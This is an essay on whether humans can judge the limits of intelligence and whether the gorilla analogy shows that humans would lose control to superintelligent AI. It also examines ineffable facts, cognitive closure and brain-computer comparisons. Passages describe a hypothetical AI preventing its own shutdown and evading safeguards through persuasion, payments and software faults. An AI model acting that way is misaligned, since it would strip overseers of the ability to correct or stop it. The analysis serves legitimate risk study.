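# Whether humans can judge the limits of intelligence, and what other species suggest about controlling a more intelligent system

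## The two arguments and the terms they use

Discussions of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often rest on two claims about minds more capable than the human one. One is that nobody can tell how much better than the best human thinkers a mind could become, because the only minds available to judge are human. The other is a comparison with animals. Gorillas in the wild and animals in zoos depend on human decisions for their land, their food and often their survival, and many people expect humans to depend on a far more intelligent machine in a similar way.

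The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the term "gorilla problem" for the question of whether humans could keep their autonomy alongside machines more intelligent than they are. The AI researcher Richard Ngo set out a "second species argument" in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton have made similar arguments. The doubters include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly. Russell tried to answer all four in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019).

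### Four terms

Intelligence here means a cluster of abilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses the word loosely for what humans do better than other species, namely planning, reasoning, learning, remembering, imagining, experimenting, explaining themselves, communicating and working together. A system is more intelligent than humans if it is better than they are at such things. Kelly and others doubt that "smarter than humans" means anything, because the cluster has many dimensions. Carlsmith replies that houses also differ in many ways, and a mansion can still be better to live in than a shack.

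Carlsmith deliberately left "achieving objectives" out of the definition. The best-known formal definition puts it at the centre. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, began from the admission that "nobody really knows what intelligence is", collected informal definitions from experts and distilled them into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, meaning a world with a rule for giving rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that generates the environment. The sum covers every computable environment, so the score is an average of the agent's success at all computable tasks, with simple tasks weighted most heavily. An agent that takes control of its surroundings whenever doing so increases its reward will tend to score higher. Defenders of the animal comparison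 need to establish a link between intelligence and control, and under this measure the link would hold partly by definition. Carlsmith's list of abilities leaves the link as a question of fact, which is a good reason to prefer the list here.

Other definitions would rank the same systems differently. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a program that outperforms people after being trained on a large part of the internet might still count as less intelligent than they are. Adams (2026) complained in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, a post on an investment firm's blog, that predictions of AI catastrophe depend on a word with no technical definition. The complaint is fair up to a point, but it is weaker against claims that can be restated in terms of planning, learning or persuasion, and Carlsmith invites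 readers to restate them that way.

A ceiling is the highest level of performance that any possible mind could reach, on one task or across tasks. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, explained the idea with games. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy, and no mind can improve on it. Chess also has one, which is to search every line of play to the end of the game and pick the best. That search is far too large to carry out, so players can approach the ceiling without reaching it.

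A mathematical agent called AIXI has the highest possible Legg and Hutter score across all tasks. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis, updates the probability of each as observations come in, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under the resulting mixture. No computer could run AIXI, but *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), uses it as the end point of a continuum that real systems can approach but never reach. AIXI is best only on average, and a specialised program may beat it on a particular set of tests, so different systems can set the ceiling across all tasks and the ceiling on one task.

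In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord lists several limits that are lower than these theoretical ones: the energy and matter of a single solar system, the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, the information in the training data, and the limitations of whatever AI system begins the process of improvement. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, any of the last four could be the cause, and we would learn little from the stop about the limit of intelligence itself. Ord adds that a perfect reasoner would still need experiments to gain knowledge and could still lose a game whose rules favoured the other side.

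A superintelligence is a system that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. "Nearly all" excludes what *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls a savant, a system far beyond humans in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It also excludes most of what the US government now calls "Super Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order that replaces "Artificial Intelligence" with that term, but the order keeps the old legal definition, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). A program that recommends films can therefore be "Super Intelligence" in a federal document.

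Any definition relative to humans shifts over time, because people become more capable as their tools improve. Genewein and colleagues take this to an absurd extreme, in which humans could match a superintelligence at anything by building one and asking it. To rule this out, they specify the humans and technology used for comparison. Their superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. This standard is much higher than outperforming the best individual, and much of the disagreement over whether superintelligence is close may come from people using different standards.

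Control is the ability to decide what a system does and to correct or stop it, even against its own tendencies. If a system does what people want because its tendencies happen to agree with theirs, their control is untested until they want it to stop and its objective gives it a reason to continue. Alan Turing considered turning off the power "at strategic moments" as a way to keep thinking machines subservient. Russell objects that a superintelligent machine would foresee the attempt and prevent it. The machine would need no wish to live, because being off would keep it from reaching its objective.

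Control is also separate from good treatment. A zoo animal may be well fed and kindly kept, but it cannot decide whether to leave its enclosure. The definition also does not imply that humans should always keep control. Carlsmith is concerned with disempowerment that artificial systems impose on people, and he leaves open that sharing power may sometimes be right.

### Three separate questions

These terms help separate three questions that people often confuse: where the ceiling is, how far above humans a given system is, and who ends up in control. Answering one rarely answers another. In tic-tac-toe, the ceiling is known exactly, and a careful adult can play as well as a perfect machine. A calculator is far better than any human at arithmetic but has no control over people, while a jailer may have complete control over a prisoner who is just as intelligent.

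Russell thinks some dismissals of AI risk hardly merit refutation, including the remark that worries about superintelligence are overblown because no physical quantity, intelligence included, can be infinite. The conclusion about control does not follow from the premise that intelligence has a ceiling, because a finite ceiling could still lie well above the point at which humans lose control.

People on the worried side make similar jumps. In a passage Giella quotes, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He moves directly from the size of the gap to the question of control, and he gives the size as a number without a scale. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Sanders and Casar, combines the two questions in its definition.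 It counts a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Lawmakers may have good reasons for a definition that broad, but in an argument it would hide the step from how able a system is to whether humans can control it, which is the part most in dispute.

The size of a gap depends on the scale used to measure it, so a phrase like "1000x" is unclear unless the scale is given. In chess, Elo ratings measure playing strength, and the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected score between them. Ord explains that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths equals the odds that one beats the other. In a game without draws, a machine a thousand times stronger than its human opponent on the basic measure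 would win about 999 games in every 1,000. The same gap is 1,200 points on the Elo scale. If the machine gained those points at a steady rate, its progress would be linear on the Elo scale and exponential on the basic measure. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) makes the same point against forecasts of exponential growth in intelligence.

In Hutter's starker version of the problem, perfect chess has an intelligence of 1 and a program improves from 0.99 to 0.999, which is a tiny gain on that scale. If the score I is replaced with 1/(1 − I), which ranks all players in the same order, the program improves from 100 to 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more natural for chess, but the ranking alone doesn't determine which scale to use. A claim about how far a system surpasses humans therefore has to specify the task, the scale and the humans. It also helps to specify the kind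 of superiority. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) summarises Bostrom as distinguishing a mind that works like a human but faster, a mind made of many cooperating parts like a group of humans, and a mind that can do what humans cannot do at all. "A thousand times" has an obvious meaning only for the first.

### How the arguments connect

The ceiling claim and the animal comparison often appear together because a line of reasoning leads from one to the other. Written out, it runs like this:

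1. Humans cannot see the ceiling of intelligence.
2. So they cannot estimate the gap between themselves and a future system.
3. So they cannot match their safeguards to that gap.
4. Lacking an estimate, they look for an existing example of such a gap and find it between humans and other animals.
5. In that example the more intelligent party is in control.
6. So humans should expect to lose control to a much more intelligent system.

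Carlsmith is confident that human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". Hutter thinks so too, but says he cannot rule out that humans are already close to the best possible. Walsh sees no reason to place the limit either near human intelligence or far beyond it. Carlsmith's confidence is compatible with the claim that nobody can tell how high the limit is, because a person can know that it is above human ability without knowing how far above.

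An unseen ceiling on intelligence is weaker evidence for an unknown gap than it seems. The ceiling sets only the largest possible gap, and a real system may stop far below it for any of the reasons on Ord's list. We can also measure an existing system without knowing the ceiling, just as a coach can time a sprinter without knowing the limits of the human body. A better reason to think the gap is unknown is that our measurements may fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures them by how long their tasks would take a skilled person. Ord notes that these tasks go up to 16 hours of human work, and METR says the current version cannot give estimates beyond that. Hutter expects a more radical failure, in which unaided humans watching a society of rapidly improving machine minds would soon be unable to recognise what they saw as intelligence. If he is right, the problem would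 affect present systems as well as future ones, and it would come from the limits of human observation, however high the ceiling was.

Whether an unknown gap makes safeguards useless depends on the safeguard. A locked room or an off switch works only if the system cannot get around it, so relying on one requires some idea of what the system can do. For AI systems that help build their successors, Ord mentions measures including limits on how fast capabilities may rise each month, enforced pauses at set levels, and bans on certain methods. These require measuring progress along the way, but not estimating where the process ends. An unknown gap is therefore a stronger argument against relying on containment than against safeguards in general. Anyone arguing that all safeguards are useless must also show that these other measures would fail.

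The argument draws on other species because few cases are available. Ngo concedes that the evolution of human intelligence and the development of AI are not fully analogous, but uses the comparison because humans are "the best example we currently have" of general intelligence. This is a reasonable starting point, but it fits poorly with the ceiling claim. If humans cannot estimate the gap between themselves and a future system, they cannot know that it will resemble the gap between gorillas and humans. It might be much narrower, or so wide that the comparison with gorillas understates the problem. If the ceiling claim is taken strictly, the animal cases can show that some gaps in intelligence go together with a loss of control, but not that this one will.

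Even that more limited use assumes that intelligence put humans in charge, and Carlsmith calls the argument from chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight". Hinton, who takes the danger seriously, has pointed to a mother and her baby as a case where the less intelligent party directs the more intelligent one. Ngo's version also depends on premises about the goals and autonomy of AI systems, and facts about gorillas can't establish those premises.

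The animal comparison can also hold without the ceiling claim. Even if researchers located the ceiling precisely and found it only modestly above the best human minds, a system at that level, running in a million copies at a thousand times human speed, could still present humans with the gorilla problem. Conversely, the ceiling might be immensely high and impossible for humans to locate, while every system anyone built remained easy to correct and switch off.

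## Why a mind may be unable to see its own limits

The claim that humans cannot find the upper limit of intelligence depends on an older philosophical question, whether there are truths that no human could ever conceive of. If there are, a more capable mind might know about subjects that humans cannot name, and humans would struggle to judge how far ahead it was. Thomas Nagel argued in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that such truths may exist.

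### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Nagel considers people with a permanent mental age of nine. They can never conceive of some things that ordinary adults can, because no amount of teaching would give them all the necessary concepts. He then imagines beings whose minds are as far above his own as his is above those people's. Such beings might conceive of things that ordinary adults never could.

Nagel is concerned only with what people could never learn to conceive with the kind of mind they have. As Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability*, someone who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it falling, but could easily learn. Dramatically improving someone's mind would not make such things conceivable to us, since that person would no longer be one of "us" in Nagel's sense.

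Nagel's opponents hold that whatever exists must be something humans could come to conceive. He counts this as a form of idealism, the family of views on which reality depends in some way on minds, and says that at first sight it seems "crazily self-important". But he thinks its defenders have an argument, which runs roughly as follows in Edward's reconstruction:

1. The thesis is false only if it makes sense to speak of something humans could never conceive.
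2. To speak of such a thing, humans have to use general concepts they already have, such as existence or truth.
3. That makes sense only if a general concept can apply to a thing while some of the thing's other properties lie beyond human concepts.
4. No general concept can do this. If one applies to a thing, then concepts within human grasp are enough to describe all of the thing's properties.
5. So it makes no sense to speak of something humans could never conceive, and the thesis stands.

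Nagel rejects the fourth step. Suppose some being has a concept for a kind of animal no human has met, and truly says that such an animal exists. Because humans share the concept of existence, the fourth step implies that they can acquire every other concept needed to describe the animal. But the nine-year-olds have the concept of truth, and it applies to theorems they will never grasp. The general concepts of ordinary adults may likewise apply to things that their more specific concepts cannot describe.

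Edward objects that Nagel never answers the reasons people have given for the fourth step. Nagel presents his opponents as simply asserting it, although he also says that nobody would hold their view without philosophical reasons. Edward compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive. The complaint is fair, but Nagel's example also gives a case in which one group's general concepts do reach beyond their specific ones, so anyone who defends the fourth step has to explain why ordinary adults are different.

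Donald Davidson, whom Nagel names as one of these idealists, argued in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" that another group's beliefs could not be "largely true but not translatable" into our language. His reason was that we have no understanding of truth in a language apart from translation. He drew on the logician Alfred Tarski, who tied the truth of a sentence to a statement of the conditions under which it holds. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Here "snow is white" translates the German sentence. Davidson concluded that if a foreign sentence cannot be translated, we have no basis for calling it true.

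This is a serious reason, and Nagel's chapter doesn't discuss the appeal to Tarski. Still, the nine-year-olds seem to have some basis for calling adults' sentences true without being able to translate them. They can see that the adults' bridges stay up and their eclipse predictions come true. If that is enough for the children, it would be enough for ordinary adults facing a mind equally far ahead of them.

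### Facts that no human could state

In *Intellectual Humility and the Limits of Conceptual Representation*, the philosopher Thomas Hofweber (2016) contrasts two kinds of ignorance. Nobody will ever know whether the number of *Tyrannosaurus rex* that ever lived was odd or even, but anyone can ask. The deeper kind is ignorance of ineffable facts, which people cannot even ask about because humans cannot represent them in thought or language, even in principle.

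Facts that humans lack only the time or memory to state are not beyond them in principle. In *Are There Ineffable Aspects of Reality?*, Hofweber (2018) gives the example of the distances between all the grains of sand on Earth, of which there are about 10^24. Nobody could live long enough to state all the distances, but a human could state any one of them, and could state them all with unlimited time and memory. To identify facts that are beyond humans in a stronger sense, Hofweber imagines a being that knows the fact and has also mastered a human language. If the being could not communicate the fact, however hard it tried, the fact is ineffable for humans.

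Nobody can give an example of an ineffable fact, so the case for them has to be indirect. One of Hofweber's arguments is an analogy. The squirrel outside his office window cannot represent the fact that social media are central to marketing. Aliens or gods might be to humans what humans are to the squirrel, and they could list facts that are ineffable for us. The argument doesn't require them to exist, since the facts they would list are there either way. David Wolpert makes a similar comparison in an excerpt published by the Santa Fe Institute, where he is a professor. His dog can fetch a ball, but he suspects it cannot imagine that the can its food comes in began as rock.

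Real abilities may not fit the analogy's ladder, which places squirrels below humans and aliens above. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* endorses the philosopher Susan Schneider's criticism of the similar idea that AI advances in a line from narrow abilities to human-level intelligence and then beyond. Savant systems do not fit on that line, and such a mind could know things humans cannot while missing things any child knows.

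Hofweber's other argument distinguishes the facts that obtain from the facts human minds can represent. If the two matched exactly, the match would need an explanation, and he finds none in the usual picture of minds and reality. Human minds developed to deal with medium-sized, fairly stable objects, some edible and some dangerous, so it would be odd if they were equipped to represent every fact.

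In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, Wolpert (2022) gives a reason to expect human intelligence to be poorly matched to reality. Brain tissue uses a great deal of energy, so natural selection should leave an animal with little more intelligence than it needs to survive. He is also suspicious of how well human notation appears to suit reality. All human mathematics consists of finite strings of symbols, as does human language, and all of physics rests on that mathematics. An ant that could state the laws of the universe only as pheromone trails might likewise conclude that pheromone trails suit the universe well.

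Wolpert also turns the comparison with other species into a statistical argument. Every other species that has lived on Earth lacks the abilities needed to understand all of reality, since each fails to understand parts of human science. By Laplace's rule of succession, if all n cases so far have had some feature, the probability that the next one has it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. Wolpert admits that this is crude. A more serious problem is that the test uses human science as its standard, so humans could not have failed it. A species that did understand everything would find all the others deficient, apply the same rule, and wrongly conclude that it was almost certainly deficient too.

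The argument from coincidence is therefore the best of the three, though its conclusion is modest. The conclusion is only that human thought is unlikely to match reality exactly, and a single ineffable fact would prevent an exact match.

### Integers among the fractions

Hofweber asks why people never run into ineffable facts, if there are any. A creature that could think only of things whose English names begin with "b" would constantly notice its limitation, because it would see things it had no concept for and find scientific questions it could not answer. Humans don't seem to have this experience.

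He explains this by imagining that the integers are thinkers and that the world consists of numbers. The thinkers have a name for each integer, some basic logic, and the concepts of addition, subtraction and multiplication. They can ask for 2 + 2, 8 − 10 or 7 × 8, and the answers are 4, −2 and 56. Adding, subtracting or multiplying integers always gives another integer, which mathematicians describe by saying that the integers are closed under these operations. The thinkers therefore have a name for the answer to every question they can ask.

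Now suppose that their world also contains fractions. Infinitely many of them lie between 1 and 2, but adding, subtracting and multiplying integers only produces integers. Dividing 1 by 2 would produce a fraction, but these thinkers have no concept of division. A limit would appear to them as a question they couldn't answer, and since they have no such question, they will naturally conclude that only integers exist.

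Some limits would be easier to notice. Thinkers who had only the whole numbers from zero upwards could not subtract 7 from 4, so they would know that something was missing. Hofweber expects a system of thought with gaps like this to keep developing until it is more or less closed, so that its own operations rarely lead to something it cannot represent. After that, there is little pressure to develop further, however much lies outside the system.

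Even a great discovery might not reveal how much was still missing. Hofweber points out that if the integers somehow acquired ½, they could reach 1½, 2½ and many other numbers. They could also multiply ½ by itself to get ¼, and then ⅛, but they would never reach ⅓. Their enlarged system would be closed again, so even after learning that their old idea of reality was far too small, they would have no sign that the new one was too small as well.

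Hofweber suggests that humans may be in much the same position. They can represent the causes of the events they can represent, and the explanations of the facts they can represent, so looking for causes and explanations never leads them to anything they can't represent. He calls this the sub-algebra hypothesis, after the algebraic term for a smaller closed system inside a larger one, such as the integers with their three operations.

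Hofweber's example works only if the integers' language has no variables and no words like "some" or "all", a restriction he mentions only in a footnote. With those, the integers could ask whether any number gives 1 when doubled. They would probably answer no, but the question would draw attention to the place where ½ belongs. Human mathematicians extended their number systems partly by taking equations like that one seriously. Human languages have the missing words, and Hofweber concedes that people can ask at least one question they could not answer, which is what all the ineffable truths are. He claims only that human thought is closed for nearly all purposes. His example shows that a mind can be unable to see its own limits, but it's much weaker evidence that this is true of humans.

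The hypothesis matters only for some questions. If you want to know why your car won't start or what killed the dinosaurs, the answer is a cause or an explanation that humans can express. Ineffable facts make no difference to such questions, so Hofweber sees no need for extra humility. He does recommend humility about metaphysical questions that concern the whole of reality, such as whether everything is material. If integers could think, they would find it obvious that everything is an integer, and they would be wrong. People who find materialism obvious may be making the same mistake. Hofweber denies that worrying about ineffable facts is like worrying about invisible people in the room, because nobody has any reason to believe in invisible people, whereas the squirrel and the unexplained match are reasons to believe in ineffable facts.

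By this division, we should be as suspicious of confident claims about the upper limit of intelligence as Hofweber is of grand metaphysics, because such claims cover every possible mind. How a particular machine compares with a particular person is an ordinary question.

Wolpert would probably dispute Hofweber's starting point that people never run into their limits. He points to things that physicists treat as random, such as the outcomes of quantum measurements, or as arbitrary, such as the values of the physical constants. A mind with greater abilities might be able to explain them. If so, ordinary science has already run into the limits of human thought, and scientists have described what they couldn't explain as chance or brute fact. Wolpert offers this only as a possibility, but it weakens Hofweber's claim because people could reach a limit without recognizing it.

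### Testing for a limit from inside

Wolpert then asks whether anyone could test if human science and mathematics will ever capture all of physical reality. He sees no way to settle this by reasoning alone. Nobody can rule out that something inconceivable affects what humans perceive, or confirm it by giving an example. He compares humans with a paramecium, a single-celled organism that finds its way by sensing chemicals. It cannot answer questions about physics or even conceive of a question. Humans may lack something just as basic. Wolpert accepts that this could apply to his own essay, which is a series of questions, because questions may be the wrong tool altogether.

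Minds can still discover some of their own limits. Kurt Gödel, for example, proved that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic, and a computer could list the axioms, then some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor refuted from them. Adding one of those statements as a new axiom gives a stronger system, but that system has unprovable statements of its own, and so on without end. Wolpert sets such results aside and asks about limits that nobody can describe, because people can conceive of anything they can describe this precisely.

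Wolpert does list some ways people might learn more. They might build a computer that exceeds the known limits of computation, extend their own abilities, or learn to communicate with whales or extraterrestrials. They might also create biological or artificial successors with greater cognitive abilities. He thinks these successors will probably arrive within 50 to 100 years, and suggests that humans ask them.

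Adults can tell the nine-year-olds that there are truths they will never grasp, and the children have good reason to believe it, but they still do not learn what those truths are. Similarly, under Hofweber's test for ineffable facts, the more capable being can report that it knows something it cannot convey, but little else. The listener has to take much of this on trust, and the being's word alone would be weak evidence if it had reasons to exaggerate or hide its abilities.

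### The child and the mate in four

Hofweber makes the case for ineffable facts but ends up rejecting them. His arguments assume that facts form an independent realm, of which a mind can capture more or less, and he thinks this assumption is a mistake about language. On his view, the words "that snow is white" in "she believes that snow is white" specify what she believes without naming an object such as a fact or a proposition. Similarly, "everything" in "humans can represent everything" generalises over what people can say in their own language, so the statement is true. He adds that electrons would still exist without us, and that only the range of possible facts about them depends on human minds. Hofweber (2023) defends the view in the book *Idealism and the Harmony of Thought and Reality*, and Eklund (2025), reviewing it for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, describes its case as primarily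 linguistic.

Hofweber thinks the question is largely an empirical one about how people use such words, so it is hard to be confident in either answer. More importantly here, he grants that even if humans can represent every fact, aliens could still have better spaceships, and conquering Earth "might be a walk in the park for them". Their advantage would then have to come from something other than access to facts that humans cannot state.

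Edward describes an advantage of this kind. A child who knows the rules of chess watches two adults play until one resigns. The child asks why, and the adults explain that the other player could have forced checkmate in four moves. They demonstrate the moves on the board, but the child cannot follow. The adults then test the child and find that the child understands simpler checkmates but will always have trouble with ones like this. The child has every concept the explanation uses, including king, move and checkmate, but lacks the power to put them together.

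Edward uses the example against the third step of the idealist argument. Even if human concepts were enough to describe everything, there could still be correct descriptions that no human could understand. He also uses it to defend Davidson against the charge of idealism. Davidson's claim is about what a language can express, so it leaves open that superior beings might state truths that translate into English but that no English speaker could follow.

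Chess provides a simple example of this. In a mate in four, the defender replies three times before the final move. With ten legal replies each time, a complete explanation would have to cover 1,000 lines of play. A patient child could check any one of them, but it is hard to hold enough of them in mind together to see that they all end in checkmate.

Hofweber would probably group much of this with the grains of sand, as a shortage of time and memory, which he deliberately leaves out. That makes sense for a theory of what exists, but less sense for anyone facing an opponent, such as a chess player with limited time. Limited time and memory may be the decisive weakness when people try to judge a mind that plans better than they do.

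If a machine tried to get around a safeguard, its plan would probably involve messages, payments, passwords, software faults and persuasion. Humans have concepts for all of these, but knowing every kind of action available to the machine would protect people no more than knowing the rules of a game protects a child playing against an adult. Approving the machine's actions one at a time would not be enough either. The child can confirm that each of the adult's moves is legal and still not see where they lead. Notes, computers and other people may partly compensate for this limit, as critics of cognitive closure argue against philosophers such as Colin McGinn.

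Being unable to follow a plan is easier to detect than missing a concept. Someone who lacks a concept may never meet a question that reveals the gap, but a child who cannot follow a chess opponent's plan can still watch the game continue and see the king trapped. Someone who plays a stronger opponent often enough will learn that the opponent is stronger, and by roughly how much, without understanding any of the winning plans.

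### How much an unseen limit proves

These arguments make it likely that human thought has limits, including some that humans cannot see, but they do not show where those limits are. Hofweber asks whether the ineffable is a small part of reality or most of it, and the argument from coincidence is compatible with both. Wolpert writes as if human science has captured only a small part of reality, but his evolutionary evidence supports only the weaker claim that future minds will probably have abilities that present ones lack.

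The arguments also provide little evidence about how much a mind would gain by going beyond the human limit. A thinker who knew only the integers would be missing infinitely many numbers, but learning the fractions would not change their answer to 7 × 8. New concepts do sometimes help with familiar questions. Mathematicians have used complex numbers to prove theorems about the primes, and a mind with concepts that humans lack might find similar shortcuts through problems that humans already care about. Nobody can infer how often that would happen from the existence of a limit.

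The child, by contrast, lacks no concept but would lose nearly every game. A mind that was only moderately better than humans at combining ordinary ideas could have an overwhelming advantage, while one that grasped a vast number of truths humans cannot conceive could gain no practical advantage from them. The claim that humans cannot see the upper limit of intelligence is therefore poor evidence about how a contest with a more capable mind would go. The child's losses are better evidence, although they are evidence only about chess.

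## Whether human intelligence is already near the maximum

The child who could not follow a mate in four had every concept in the explanation. Some people think adults are in the same position with every problem. They already have the right kind of mind, and only time, memory and effort separate them from any answer that exists. On this view humans are near the maximum in one important sense, because another mind could have more of the same abilities but could not be a better kind of mind.

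The physicist David Deutsch defends a version of the view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he describes people as universal explainers, able to understand anything that has an explanation. The science writer John Horgan asked him about consciousness and reported his reply in Scientific American: "nothing worth understanding will always remain a mystery". The word "worth" makes this hard to refute, since anyone could dismiss a mystery that is never solved as not worth understanding. The physicist Martin Rees disagrees with Deutsch. He thinks there may be concepts, crucial to physics, that humans are no more aware of than a monkey is of Darwinism, and that humans may reach such limits first in studying very complex systems such as brains. Horgan is also a pessimist, but he expects superintelligent machines to be just as baffled as humans by their own existence, which would mean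 that humans and machines share at least one limit.

### Universal learners

*Why do people think humans are stupid?*, a post by DragonGod on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the human brain is a universal learner and that no higher kind of learner is possible. Some concepts are too large for anyone's working memory, DragonGod says, but people can work around this limit with pen and paper or a laptop. Given enough time, a motivated human with good resources seems able to grasp anything. On this view, humans can solve problems that chimpanzees never will, but no machine would have the same advantage over humans.

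The idea that human intelligence is already near the maximum comes from computer science. An adding machine does one job, while a universal computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, so it can eventually solve any problem that another computer can. A person with a pencil can also follow any program step by step. But two minds can be equally universal and still differ enormously in how much they get done in a given time. If a processor takes two billion steps a second and a person takes one, the person needs about 63 years without sleep to reproduce one second of the processor's work.

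One reader asked DragonGod whether a human with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, then asked the same about 80 and 90, and finally asked at what IQ the answer becomes yes. This is a good objection, because if universality comes in degrees, some mind could have more of it than the cleverest human, and if it has a sharp boundary, someone should be able to say roughly where that falls among people. DragonGod grants that humans may be the dumbest universal learners, which concedes most of the case that human intelligence is not near the maximum.

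Another reader argued that people are probably about as unintelligent as a species can be and still build a civilisation, because they built one almost as soon, on an evolutionary timescale, as their brains allowed it. This is a reasonable argument against the idea that evolution stopped at a peak of intelligence. It is weakened by the fact that people with essentially modern brains lived without cities for many thousands of years, which suggests that intelligence alone did not determine when civilisation began.

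DragonGod also concedes that a machine able to think about many things at once might have a huge advantage, and might finish in a reasonable time what would take human scientists centuries, but doubts that it could solve problems humans would never solve. The doubt may be justified, but such a limit would be of little help to people who have to deal with the machine, because they could not solve a problem in time if it took them three centuries.

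### Cognitive closure and its critics

Several well-known thinkers hold that humans will never be able to answer some questions. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls this condition cognitive closure. He thinks people understand things by breaking them into simple elements that interact in lawlike ways, and that consciousness has an explanation that doesn't take that form. The linguist Noam Chomsky considers it a truism that a biological organ such as the brain has limits, and that some problems must therefore remain mysteries. The philosopher Jerry Fodor holds that there must be thoughts humans cannot think, regardless of how the mind evolved, because any finite mind has a structure that determines which thoughts it can have.

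Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, reply that these arguments confuse several kinds of limit. They first distinguish representational access from imaginative understanding. People have representational access to something if they have an accurate theory or formal description of it, and imaginative understanding if they also grasp that theory intuitively.

Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. A square that moves through a third dimension sweeps out a cube, and a cube that moves through a fourth sweeps out a tesseract. The cube has 8 corners at the start and 8 at the end, so the tesseract has 16. The tesseract has 32 edges: the cube's 12 at the start, its 12 at the end, and the 8 paths its corners trace. Anyone can follow this count, and mathematicians can work out the shape's symmetries and its shadows in three dimensions, but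 hardly anyone would claim to picture a tesseract the way they can picture a cube.

Quantum mechanics is a more important case because it describes the real world. Physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions, so they clearly have representational access. But the theory uses amplitudes, which can be negative or complex numbers, and squaring an amplitude's size gives a probability. Suppose a particle can reach a detector by two routes, with amplitudes of ½ and −½. Its chance of arriving is ¼ if only one route is open, but zero if both are open, because the amplitudes cancel. Nothing in everyday life behaves this way, even though the arithmetic is easy.

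Boudry and colleagues argue that quantum mechanics poses a dilemma for McGinn and Chomsky. If humans count as cognitively closed to the quantum world, then closure is compatible with having an excellent theory, and people might one day have an equally good theory of consciousness. If they do not, then feeling baffled by consciousness is weak evidence of closure, because quantum mechanics is baffling too. McGinn's evidence consists largely of such feelings, and he writes that people's heads spin when they think about how brains produce minds.

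The paper then distinguishes the limits of a bare brain from those of people using mind extensions, which include instruments, writing, mathematics, computers and other people. A bare brain cannot detect ultraviolet light or model the Earth's climate, but people with these extensions do both. Probably no single physicist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, although the physicists together do. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago and reporting that humans, whose brains evolved among slow, medium-sized objects, would never understand curved space. The report would have been wrong, even though human biology has barely changed since.

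They also think a limit would probably feel more like a swamp than a wall, with each step taking more effort than the last but no particular step being impossible. Intuition also improves gradually. A beginner in quantum mechanics has to trust the mathematics, while an expert can often sense that an answer is wrong before doing the detailed calculation. People once found it absurd that the Earth moves or that solid objects are mostly empty space, but those ideas are now much less shocking.

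This is a strong answer to anyone who is certain that humans will never solve a given problem. Boudry and colleagues argue that a pessimist could justify that certainty only by showing that no possible combination of mind extensions would help, including those nobody has invented yet. They accept that inquiry might someday end and say only that it is too early to predict that it will.

Their argument gives much less support to the claim that humans are near the maximum. A swamp slows everyone down, but a stronger walker still gets further across. If the future mind extensions they appeal to include AI systems, then humans can by definition do whatever their machines can do, however limited human minds are on their own. Genewein and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the technology that the humans in their comparison may use. Boudry and colleagues also compare human thought to a universal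 computer, which has the same weakness as DragonGod's comparison. The first universal computers can in principle run the same programs as today's fastest ones, but nobody would say that the first ones were near the maximum.

### Brains and computers

Carlsmith thinks that human abilities are far from any hard limit and supports this with figures for the components of brains and computers.

| | Human brain | Computer |
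|---|---|---|
| Signals per second, for one part | some hundreds at most | about 2 billion |
| Speed of a signal | some hundreds of metres per second at most | 300 million metres per second, in optical links |
| Size | about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, inside a skull | up to a warehouse |
| Power | about 20 watts | whatever the building can supply |

A computer's parts run about ten million times faster than a brain's, and its signals travel about a million times faster. Two computers 150 kilometres apart could therefore exchange a signal as quickly as the two ends of a 15-centimetre brain. Carlsmith adds that computers have more reliable parts, do not tire, and are far easier to copy and edit than brains.

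These ratios compare individual parts, so they do not carry over directly to minds. Carlsmith puts the number of synapses per neuron at between 1,000 and 10,000, so a neuron that fires is responding to thousands of inputs, while one tick of a processor's clock accomplishes much less. The ratios suggest that a large advantage is possible, but they do not show how large it would be or that anyone knows how to obtain it.

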